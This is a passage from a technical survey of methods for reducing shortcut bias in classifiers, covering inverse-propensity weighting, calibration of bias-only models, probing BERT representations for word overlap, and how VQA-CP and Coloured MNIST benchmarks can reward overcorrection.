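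Weighting made BERT predict "entailment" much less often, whether or not that was correct. On the lexical overlap pairs, the gain on non-entailments and the loss on entailments cancel out, so average accuracy is 72.7% both with and without weights. The whole improvement comes from the other two groups, which gained about 11 and 9 points. Even there, the unweighted model may already have scored true entailments somewhat higher than non-entailments, while still labelling nearly all the pairs as entailments. Weighting could then have raised accuracy by moving the cut-off, without improving how BERT handles sentence structure.

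The recurrent network from the experiments with planted digits shows that such a shift can occur without any understanding of the sentences. After weighting, its HANS score rose from 50.6% to 52.9%, but it answered "entailment" for 77% of the pairs where this was right and 72% of those where it was wrong.

HANS scores also vary a lot between runs. Over eight runs, weighted BERT scored from 62.5% to 74.5%, the product of experts from 60.6% to 71.5%, and ordinary BERT from 58.0% to 66.0%. Weighting's 1.3-point lead over the product of experts is smaller than its standard error of about 1.8 points, and it would take about 65 runs of each method for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors. The gain over ordinary training is much more secure, at about 4.5 standard errors. But a single weighted model might show no gain, since the worst of the eight weighted runs was no better than the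 average run without weights.

### When the bias-only model is too sure of itself

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Classifiers are often used only for their top answer, but weighting uses the probability itself, so a bias-only model can be as accurate as possible and still produce bad weights if it is poorly calibrated.

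Suppose there are two labels and 80% of the pairs with a certain degree of overlap are entailments. The three bias-only models below all choose "entailment" for these pairs and are right equally often:

| Stated probability of entailment | Weight of entailments (1/p) | Weight of the rest (1/p) | Entailments' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (underconfident) | 1.67 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 1.25 | 5 | 50% |
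| 0.95 (overconfident) | 1.05 | 20 | 17% |

The underconfident model leaves most of the bias in place. The overconfident one reverses it, so that overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove two theorems about this for two labels in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. They start from the ideal solution that 1/p weighting and the product of experts share, in which the main model's probabilities are proportional to p(y|x)/p̂(y|b), where p̂ is the bias-only model's estimate. They also assume, as in the justification for the product of experts, that the bias feature and the genuine evidence are independent once the label is known.

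The first theorem concerns accuracy without the bias, which is how often the main model agrees with the answer that the genuine evidence supports. It applies to all inputs given the same probability by the bias-only model, and assumes that the two labels are equally common overall and that the true propensities in this group are close together. The calibration error is the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of the label. Once this error exceeds a certain threshold, any further increase lowers the main model's accuracy without the bias.

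The threshold depends on how clear the genuine evidence is. In the example above, stating 95% instead of 80% divides the odds of entailment by almost five. If the meaning of the sentences makes entailment 90% likely, the odds fall from 9 to about 1.9 and the main model still gives the right answer. If the meaning makes it only 60% likely, they fall from 1.5 to about 0.3 and the model no longer predicts entailment. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect calibration to matter most in tasks like language inference, where people often disagree about the correct label.

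The second theorem explains some of the accuracy lost on data that still have the bias. The ideal main model rejects the most likely label given the full input, including the bias feature, exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the full input justifies. If entailment is 90% likely given the full input but the bias-only model assigns it 95% from overlap alone, the main model will answer "non-entailment". Making an overconfident bias-only model less confident should therefore recover some accuracy on MultiNLI.

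Xiong and colleagues found that a bias-only model using Clark and colleagues' features was poorly calibrated and overconfident. They tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With T = 1.5, for example, a two-label probability of 95% becomes 88%, and the 1/p weight of the other label drops from 20 to about 8. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities, which can treat each label differently. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 9.83 to 7.70, and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 4.47.

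They then trained BERT with four objectives: 1/p weights, the product of experts, He and colleagues' version of it, and learned mixing. These are the averages over five runs (accuracy in %):

| Training objective | HANS: uncalibrated / temperature / Dirichlet | MultiNLI: uncalibrated / temperature / Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/p weights | 68.4 / 69.4 / 69.4 | 82.5 / 83.6 / 83.7 |
| Product of experts | 68.1 / 69.1 / 70.7 | 82.8 / 83.9 / 84.1 |
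| He and colleagues' version | 66.5 / 69.7 / 69.8 | 81.8 / 83.0 / 83.6 |
| Learned mixing | 65.5 / 63.2 / 62.7 | 84.1 / 84.1 / 84.3 |

Ordinary BERT scored 61.2% on HANS and 84.2% on MultiNLI. The first row also shows how weighting by 1/p performs on a natural bias. Even without calibration, the result is close to what Clark and colleagues achieved with 1 − p. Calibrating the propensities added one point on HANS, which is within the variation between runs. The gain of more than a point on MultiNLI is clearer, because those scores varied by only a few tenths. Learned mixing got worse on HANS after calibration, but the theorems don't cover it because its main model rescales the bias-only probabilities itself.

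Another bias comes from clues in the hypothesis alone. The bias-only model for it was underconfident, so calibration made the correction stronger. With 1/p weights, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 83.1% to between 82.5% and 82.8%, while accuracy on one of two "hard" subsets rose from 78.4% to between 78.6% and 78.9%. Calibration therefore doesn't always improve ordinary accuracy, and its effect depends on whether the bias-only model was overconfident or underconfident.

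Using only the product of experts, Xiong and colleagues also set the temperature by hand, from 0.7 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and measured accuracy on MultiNLI. Accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident, as the second theorem predicts. This shows the effect of confidence rather than calibration, since a very high temperature would make the bias-only model's probabilities uniform and turn the method back into ordinary training. In a separate test, also with the product of experts, they used Dirichlet calibrators saved at different stages of fitting. The main model's accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests for MultiNLI and FEVER was lower when the remaining calibration error was larger.

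Calibration did not consistently improve results on image classification. Xiong and colleagues suggest that moderate errors in the propensities do less harm there because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird or an elephant.

### A bias-only model trained on 2,000 pairs

Clark and colleagues knew to look for word overlap because McCoy and colleagues had already found it. Utama and colleagues wanted a bias-only model for datasets that nobody has studied as closely. In their experiment with planted digits, BERT learned the shortcut early in training, which suggested that a copy trained on very little data might learn mostly shortcuts. For MultiNLI, they trained such a copy for three passes on 2,000 pairs, about 0.5% of the training set. They used its predictions on the remaining pairs to compute 1 − p weights for the main model.

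They chose the sample size and the number of passes without looking at HANS. The small-sample model had to get about 60% to 70% of the unseen training pairs right, and more than 90% of its predictions had to have a confidence above 0.9. In a trial with 5,000 pairs and a single pass, most predictions had a confidence of only about 0.4, which would have made the weights too similar.

These criteria select an overconfident model by design. A classifier that assigns more than 90% probability to nearly all its predictions but is wrong at least 30% of the time produces 1 − p weights that are mostly close to 0 or 1. The main model then trains largely on the pairs that the small-sample model got wrong, whatever the reason.

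On HANS, this worked about as well as the overlap features. BERT's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, or to 69.7% when the weights became more equal during training. But its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%, a loss of 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 for Clark and colleagues' weights. Calibration may reduce this loss. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with 1/p weights and a small-sample bias-only model, Dirichlet calibration raised accuracy from 78.7% to 81.5% on MultiNLI and from 64.7% to 68.2% on HANS. The MultiNLI gain is uncertain because the uncalibrated runs varied widely.

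The trade-off was harsher on the Quora pairs. Utama and colleagues trained the bias-only model on just 500 pairs and tested the main model on PAWS, the question pairs with misleading word overlap. They measured F1, which combines how many items of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. F1 rose from 17.6 to 69.9 for PAWS pairs that aren't duplicates, but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 for PAWS duplicates and from 87.9 to 75.7 for duplicates in Quora's own data.

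Utama and colleagues trained ten small-sample models on different samples of MultiNLI to check what such models learn. One failed to learn anything, which was easy to spot. The other nine were right on 79% to 85% of the pairs that a simple overlap model could solve, and on 56% to 59% of the rest. There was a similar gap between pairs that a hypothesis-only model could solve and those it couldn't, so the small-sample models had evidently picked up at least two biases at once.

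This breadth may help on other datasets, although the evidence comes from confidence regularisation, not weighting. With overlap features, that method raised accuracy on two of four other inference datasets and lowered it slightly on the other two. With the small-sample model, it raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023) points out that each of the usual challenge sets targets one particular bias, while the biases in real data can be complex and hard to name. A good HANS score is therefore limited evidence that a model no longer relies on shortcuts.

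### Reading overlap from the model's representations

One might expect a model that no longer trusts overlap to stop keeping track of it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a finished model's internal representations. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train BERT on MultiNLI, with or without a correction for bias.
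2. Remove its final classification layer and record the vector that it computes for each sentence pair.
3. Collect pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and an equal number in which they don't.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from the vectors alone.

A second probe did the same for subsequences. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a probe with enough training data may learn to extract even well-hidden information. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how much the vectors help to compress the answers. The measure is based on a hypothetical sender and receiver who both have the vectors. The sender transmits the yes-or-no answers in blocks. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The message needs fewer bits when the probe predicts better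 and learns sooner. Compression is the number of bits without the probe divided by the number with it, so a score of 1 means that the vectors don't help.

They tested a generalisation of the 1 − p weights, in which the loss for each pair is

−(1 − p)^γ × log q,

where q is the main model's probability for the correct label and a larger γ strengthens the correction. The bias-only model used overlap features, or was a BERT trained on a small sample, or was TinyBERT, a much smaller network. The table gives the main results, with HANS accuracy only for pairs that are not entailments:

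| Main model | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | – | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before training on MultiNLI | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | – | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| (1 − p)^γ, trained jointly | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| (1 − p)^γ | Small sample | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
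| (1 − p)^γ | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| (1 − p)^γ, trained jointly | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | Small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |

Ordinary training on MultiNLI already made overlap easier to extract from the model's representations, and every correction made it easier still. With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, the weights raised compression for overlap from 3.2 to 4.8 and the probe's accuracy from 88.8% to 93.6%. The same weights gave the largest gain on the HANS overlap pairs. Mendelson and Belinkov also ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the method fixed and raising γ from 1 to 4. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequences.

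The link between robustness and readability is weaker than these two results suggest. Across the eight corrected models, the correlation between compression and the gain on HANS was 0.63 for subsequences but only 0.36 for overlap. With so few models, either figure could be due to chance. Two corrections made overlap harder to read on SNLI but still improved the HANS score, and the correlation was negative for negation words in MultiNLI. The HANS column also gives a one-sided measure of robustness because it omits the true entailments, on which Clark and colleagues' weighted model lost about 20 points.

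### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that a representation contains information in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that the model's final layer uses this information, or uses it wrongly. A model might encode full overlap to identify pairs that need closer analysis. This would make sense after weighting, which shifts the emphasis within the full-overlap pairs to the ones where the obvious answer is wrong.

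Overlap correlates with entailment, so the probe could also be detecting the label that BERT is about to predict. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they analysed each label separately, which argues against this explanation. They also probed for nine general sentence properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. The corrected models encoded these about as well as ordinary BERT did, so the increase seems fairly specific to the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov do not consider the increase necessarily harmful, but they conclude that unbiased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased representations.

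The distinction matters more when the information is sensitive. Word overlap is not, and a model can hardly compare a premise with a hypothesis without encoding it. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) applied the same kind of probe to gender bias and found that it could expose superficial corrections, which improve a model's behaviour on a task without a matching change in its internal representations.

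Later work shows that a model can improve on HANS while encoding less about overlap. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) first confirmed the earlier finding with plain 1 − p weights and a TinyBERT bias-only model. Compression for overlap rose from 3.29 to 3.68 and HANS accuracy from 61.22% to 66.18%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.16% to 82.56%. They think such methods leave the biased features in the representation and change only which label the model associates with them.

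Lyu and colleagues' own method uses contrastive learning to change the representation directly. It moves the vectors of two examples closer together if they have the same label but look very different to the bias-only model, and further apart if they have different labels but look alike to that model. Compression for overlap fell to 2.79, HANS accuracy rose to 68.30%, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84.19%. When they chose the examples without regard to bias, HANS accuracy was only 63.24%, so most of the gain came from the selection. But the probe still detected overlap with 85% accuracy, so the method was far from removing it.

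*Residual Attention Debiasing* describes two other methods that intervene inside the model. One searches for the parameters behind biased predictions and removes them. The other transforms the sentence representations to break nonlinear links between bias features and predictions. A linear probe could miss such links, so a low compression score wouldn't prove that a model no longer encodes the bias.

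Removing the encoded bias completely may not be desirable. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's representations that corresponded to the shortcuts it relied on, including overlap and negation. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. RoBERTa lost only about two points on SNLI. In BERT at least, the information behind the shortcuts seems closely tied to the information needed for the task.

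Their best HANS scores came from combining a product of experts with inverse propensity weights for each label and shortcut. This raised BERT from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%, and lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by at most 1.2 points. But the product of experts alone reached 63.8% and 78.0%. With three runs per method and a spread of about four points for BERT, the weights' added benefit is too small to distinguish from chance. RoBERTa without any correction beat every corrected BERT by at least 9.5 points, so better pretraining helped more against this bias than any choice of weights.

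## Visual questions with changed answer frequencies: tests that reward overcorrection

HANS limits the reward for answering "entailment" less often, because half of its pairs are entailments. VQA-CP, a widely used test of visual question answering, has no such safeguard. In this task, a model answers a question about a photograph, but it can often guess the answer without using the photograph.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP by rearranging the VQA v2 dataset. They grouped questions that had the same type (their first few words) and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. Among "what sport" questions, for example, "tennis" is the most common answer in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

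A program that always gives the most common training answer for each question type scores 64.4% on the yes/no questions in VQA v2, but only 19.4% on those in VQA-CP. The VQA-CP score would be zero if the ten people who answered each question had always agreed.

### Almost no gain from weighting

Clark and colleagues gave their bias-only model just the question type, one of 65, and computed 1 − p weights from its predictions. They also tried two tests in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and the bias-only model picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question. TriviaQA-CP removes all questions about places, or all questions about people, from the training set and uses them as the test set. Its bias-only model receives only labels showing which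 words in the passage are names, and of what kind.

| Test | Unweighted | Weighted | Product of experts | Learned mixing | Learned mixing with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP (accuracy, %) | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places (exact matches, %) | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 | 41.15 | 47.77 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people (exact matches, %) | 39.69 | 39.96 | 40.58 | 41.31 | 44.37 |

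Weighting changed no score by more than 1.1 points, and two of the four changes were losses. Learned mixing did far better when combined with its penalty.

### Missing counterexamples and nearly equal weights

Weights based on the question type could not have restored the balance on VQA-CP, because every training answer for a question type is wrong for the test questions of that type, except where annotators disagreed. Weighting can make "tennis" count for less and other training answers for more, but no "what sport" question in training has the agreed answer "skiing", so a model has to learn what skiing looks like from other types of question. VQA-CP violates positivity by design. The product of experts, which doesn't use the 1 − p formula, gained just as little. TriviaQA-CP has the same gap, because its training set contains no questions of the kind it tests.

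The 1 − p formula can leave much of the imbalance in place when there are many possible answers. Suppose one colour is the answer to 30% of "what color" questions and seven others are the answer to 10% each. The weights are then 0.7 for the most common colour and 0.9 for the others, which reduces the most common colour's share from 30% to only 25%, compared with 12.5% if all eight were balanced.

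On SQuAD the weights must have been almost identical. The bias-only model gives every word in a sentence the same score, so if the correct sentence has 25 words, each word gets 2% when the model assigns the sentence 50%, and 0.2% when it assigns 5%. The resulting weights are 0.98 and 0.998, although the first question fits the shortcut ten times better. The product of experts used the same bias-only model and gained 4.6 points, so the weighting formula seems to be the main problem here.

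A bias-only model that sees only the question type may also miss much of the bias. Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021), in *LPF*, tested this on VQA-CP. With 1 − p weights computed from the question type, accuracy rose from 39.49% to 40.04%, close to what Clark and colleagues had found. With probabilities from a small network that saw the whole question, accuracy reached 51.57%. But nearly all the gain was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 87.3%. It rose by only 0.3 points on questions with numeric answers and 0.6 points on all others. That pattern is suspicious because of how the test works.

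### When avoiding the usual answer pays

The table compares four models on a yes/no question type for which "yes" is right 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. The third model is right 75% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". The fourth also uses the image but leans towards "no", so it gets 60% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases right.

| Model | Test like training (80% yes) | Reversed test (20% yes) | Balanced test (50% yes) | "Yes" answers on balanced test |
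|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 80% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Always "no" | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses the image | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Uses the image, leans to "no" | 66% | 84% | 75% | 35% |

On the reversed test, always answering "no" scores higher than using the image. The fourth model recognises no more than the third overall, but it scores nine points higher because it favours "no". After perfectly balanced training, a model that couldn't use the image would score 50%, because it would have no preference for either answer. A reversed test can therefore rank a method that overcorrects above one that corrects the bias exactly.

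Some weights produce this reversal directly. *Loss re-scaling VQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2020) starts from the weight (1 − p)/p, where p is an answer's frequency for the question type. An answer's total weight is then p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p, so with two answers an 80/20 split becomes 20/80. A smoothing step reduces this to about 45/55, which is still a slight reversal. The rare answers that get these large weights probably include many votes from dissenting annotators, since the training labels record how many people gave each answer.

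The effect depended heavily on the loss. With a loss that makes the answers compete for probability, the weights raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.5% to 55.9%. With a loss that treats each answer as a separate decision, accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.8%. There the weight multiplies the loss both when the answer is right and when it is wrong, so the balance between the two doesn't change within a question type.

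Learned mixing can also reverse frequencies, because its penalty favors larger values of g, the power to which it raises the bias-only probabilities. If the bias-only model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and g = 2 makes them 16 to 1. The main model must then give "yes" odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%, to keep the combined prediction at 80%. In the eight training questions for which Clark and colleagues show g, the penalty raised it every time, and to more than 2 in five cases. These questions are only illustrations, and a g above 1 is justified where the usual answer is especially reliable, but values this high make overcorrection likely.

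### High scores without looking at the image

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how far these tests could reward overcorrection by building deliberately useless methods. One ignores the image and picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to how often that answer occurs for the question type in training. Another trains an ordinary model and always gives its second-ranked answer. A third, closer to published methods, pairs questions with the wrong images during training and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability.

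They tested each on VQA-CP and on 8,000 questions held out from its training set, which keep the training bias (accuracy in %):

| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Test: all | Held-out: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Top answer discarded | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
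| Wrong-image penalty, strong | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Discarding the top answer gained 1.8 points overall, twice the gain from Clark and colleagues' weights, but it halved accuracy on the held-out questions. The wrong-image penalty gained more than 16 points on the test but almost nothing on the "other" questions, whose answers are too varied to guess by elimination.

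The 87.3% that Liang and colleagues' weights achieved on yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence that their model uses the image. Much of learned mixing's success is weak evidence too. In a later comparison in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, Niu and Zhang (2021) found that learned mixing with the penalty gained 29 points on yes/no questions and 19 on numbers, but only 1.4 on the rest. This makes weighting's low score on VQA-CP poor evidence that it is the worse method.

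Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reached a similar conclusion about two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. The methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the models to rely on the irrelevant parts instead, the scores were 48.0% and 49.2%, and random parts worked equally well. The differences between these versions were not statistically significant.

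Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the image regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including correct ones, towards zero. When they applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% test accuracy. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training set, in this last case from 84.0% to 78.0%, and they think the models just lost some of what they had learned about the training set's answer frequencies.

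Training a model to use the right part of an image may still be useful. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the image features used in such experiments often lack the relevant information, and find that the methods can work much better when the features include it.

### Settings chosen on the test set

A method can end up reversing the training bias even if its designers didn't intend it. Researchers normally choose a method's settings on a separate validation set, but VQA-CP has no official one, and many papers have used the test set instead. This favours the settings that best avoid the usual answers. Held-out training data would favour the opposite choice, because the usual answers are mostly correct in that data.

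Clark and colleagues used the test set to choose the strength of learned mixing's penalty. This matters most on Adversarial SQuAD, where adding the penalty moved learned mixing from slightly below ordinary training to nine points above it. The best strengths in their question-answering experiments ranged from 0.2 to 2.0, so they would have been hard to guess without the test set. The 1 − p weights had no setting to tune, which makes the comparison with learned mixing's 52.05% on VQA-CP uneven.

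The bias-only model can also be tailored to the test. The one used for the SQuAD results in the table above excluded pronouns and numbers because the added sentences never share those with the question. When the bias-only model included them, learned mixing with the penalty scored 48.3 instead of 51.8.

The effect of Teney and colleagues' wrong-image penalty depends heavily on what a researcher tunes for. The penalty strength that gave the best overall test score lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. When Teney and colleagues trained and tuned on "other" questions alone, the penalty raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered held-out accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%. The 2-point gain is a more believable estimate of the penalty's benefit, though they still chose the strength on the test set.

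### Tests that expose overcorrection

The simplest safeguard is to test the same trained model on data with the training bias and on data with that bias reversed, and report both scores. In the earlier example, the model that leaned towards "no" would score 66% and 84%, and the gap would show that it had overcorrected. Many papers on VQA-CP appear to do this but retrain the model on VQA v2 for the second score. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so there is much less bias to overcorrect. For the strong wrong-image penalty, retraining showed a loss of only 2.7 points instead of 10.5.

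Niu and Zhang also tested on held-out VQA-CP training questions. Learned mixing with the penalty scored 58.4% there, about six points below Teney and colleagues' ordinary model, although the two figures come from different experiments. Niu and Zhang's own method trains a new model on a blend of the true answers and the corrected model's predictions, relying more on the true answers where the correction seems too strong. It raised the held-out score to 63.7% and lowered the VQA-CP test score by only 0.7 points.

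A balanced test does not reward a model for always choosing the rarer answer, but it can miss a milder preference for it, as the two 75% scores in the example show. Checking how often the model gives each answer reveals this preference. Clark and colleagues did such a check in their analysis of the planted digits and found that the product of experts had overcorrected.

Recent work on multimodal models, which process both text and images, has found the same problem on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are in an image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined methods meant to stop models from reporting objects that aren't there. On one part of POPE, one method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, it raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The method mostly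 moved answers towards "yes", which helped only where the model had said "yes" too rarely. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the imbalance in "yes" answers alongside accuracy, which makes such shifts visible.

Most current multimodal benchmarks instead check whether a question can be answered without its image. *MMGist* (2026) gave five language models the text of existing benchmarks and found that the models answered 66.7% of the questions about diagrams in one benchmark, AI2D. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, runs one test without the image and another without the question.

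Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, train a text-only model on part of a benchmark to see how well it can guess the answers to the rest. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". After the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess were removed, a fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it.

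Such pruning can also overcorrect. If designers remove too many questions with the usual answer, a model can score well by avoiding that answer, as it can on VQA-CP. Brown and colleagues' automated version therefore checks for new patterns after each round of removals.

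## Coloured digits: estimating the weights when nobody has named the bias

Clark and colleagues could give their bias-only model the question type because they already knew that the question alone is often enough to guess the answer. Someone with a new set of photographs usually doesn't know which biases it contains. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate the propensities with a network that receives the whole image and is trained to learn the shortcut and little else. They often test the idea on Coloured MNIST, where the researchers know the shortcut but don't give it to the algorithm.

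MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. For the coloured version, researchers pair each of the ten digits with its own colour. In the most biased version in common use, 99.5% of the training images have the colour paired with their digit, and the other 300 have one of the nine remaining colours. In the test set, colour is unrelated to the digit, so nine out of ten images are bias-conflicting and a model that uses only colour scores 10%.

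### Shortcuts that come first

The method depends on the premise, from Nam, Cha and colleagues' *Learning from Failure* (2020), that a network learns a harmful shortcut before it learns the real task. They trained a network on digits of which 99% were bias-aligned. It classified 50.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Then they made colour the target and the digit the bias feature. The correlation was as strong as before, but accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% after training on unbiased data. They concluded that a correlation does harm only when the bias feature is easier to learn than the genuine one.

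The training curves differed too. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on bias-aligned digits quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on bias-conflicting digits rose at first and began to fall only after the model had almost finished learning the aligned digits. When colour was the task, the two curves were nearly indistinguishable.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and its reliance on it grows exponentially. If the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and to zero on conflicting ones,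 even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. For a fixed share of conflicting examples, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule as well.

Early in training, the probability that a network gives to an image's label should mainly reflect the colour, so it could serve as an estimate of the propensity p(y|b), but only during that period.

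### A loss that neglects difficult examples

To prolong this stage, Nam and colleagues changed the loss of the bias-only model. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. They replaced it with generalised cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it equals 1 − p. The loss's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example counts for less when the network assigns its label a low probability.

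Suppose the network gives an aligned digit's label a probability of 0.9 and a conflicting digit's label 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the conflicting digit raises the score of its own label about ten times as strongly as the aligned one (0.99 against 0.10). At q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues used, the conflicting digit has less than half the effect of the aligned one (0.039 against 0.093). At the start of training, however, every label has a probability of about 0.1, so the factor p^q is about the same for all images. The loss can only strengthen a preference the network has already formed, so the method depends on the premise that the network learns shortcuts first.

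Their method, Learning from Failure, trains the bias-only model and the main model side by side. It weights each example in the main model's loss by its relative difficulty,

W = L_B/(L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the bias-only model and the main model. If the bias-only model gives an aligned digit's label 99% and the main model gives it 80%, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22 and the weight is 0.04. If the bias-only model gives a conflicting digit's label 1% and the main model again 80%, the weight is 0.95, about 22 times as much. Inverse propensities would differ by a factor of 99. Relative difficulty is therefore a different weight from 1/p, and it shifts throughout training because it depends on both networks. It always stays between 0 and 1.

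With 99% of the digits aligned, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, slightly above the 71.3% reached by a method that was given each image's colour. The improvement depended on the special loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the bias-only model with ordinary cross-entropy, the main model scored 49.9%, no better than without any correction, because the bias-only model had partly learned the digits.

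### Turning the probabilities into inverse propensities

Do and colleagues kept the loss but replaced the relative difficulty with the weight that theory prescribes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on the images with generalised cross-entropy for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), then freeze it.
2. Give each example the weight w = min(1/p, γ), where p is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label and γ is the cap.
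3. Multiply all the weights by 10/γ, so that the largest possible weight is 10. With a cap of 200, they then lie between 0.05 and 10.
4. Train the main model on the weighted loss. In the annealed version, every example starts with the same weight β, and after t of T steps its weight is β + t(w − β)/T.

The third step leaves the ratios between weights unchanged. The fourth addresses the slow learning that results when nearly all images have tiny weights. If 0.5% of the training images are conflicting, a batch of 128 has about a 53% chance of containing none, so more than half of the training steps would use only images with a weight near 0.05. Even so, the best settings for the digits used no annealing. Annealing did help on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose bias feature is the type of image corruption, and the best schedule there had a length of 40.

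Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, use weighted sampling instead. They also train a bias-only model with generalised cross-entropy, then draw each image with probability proportional to the size of its gradient in that model's last layer. The gradient's size is the length of the image's internal representation times the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If the model gives the correct label probability p and a single wrong label the rest, that distance is √2 × (1 − p), so the method is close to sampling by the 1 − p weight.

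Do and colleagues compared the methods using the same network architecture (accuracy in %, with the share of conflicting training images in the top row):

| Method | Digits, 0.5% | Digits, 1% | Digits, 5% | Corrupted photographs, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.18 | 87.48 | 97.04 | 28.00 |
| Learning from Failure | 93.38 | 94.09 | 97.40 | 41.95 |
| Per-sample gradient | 96.15 | 97.93 | 98.74 | 44.89 |
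| Capped 1/p weights | 95.57 | 97.18 | 98.61 | 45.76 |

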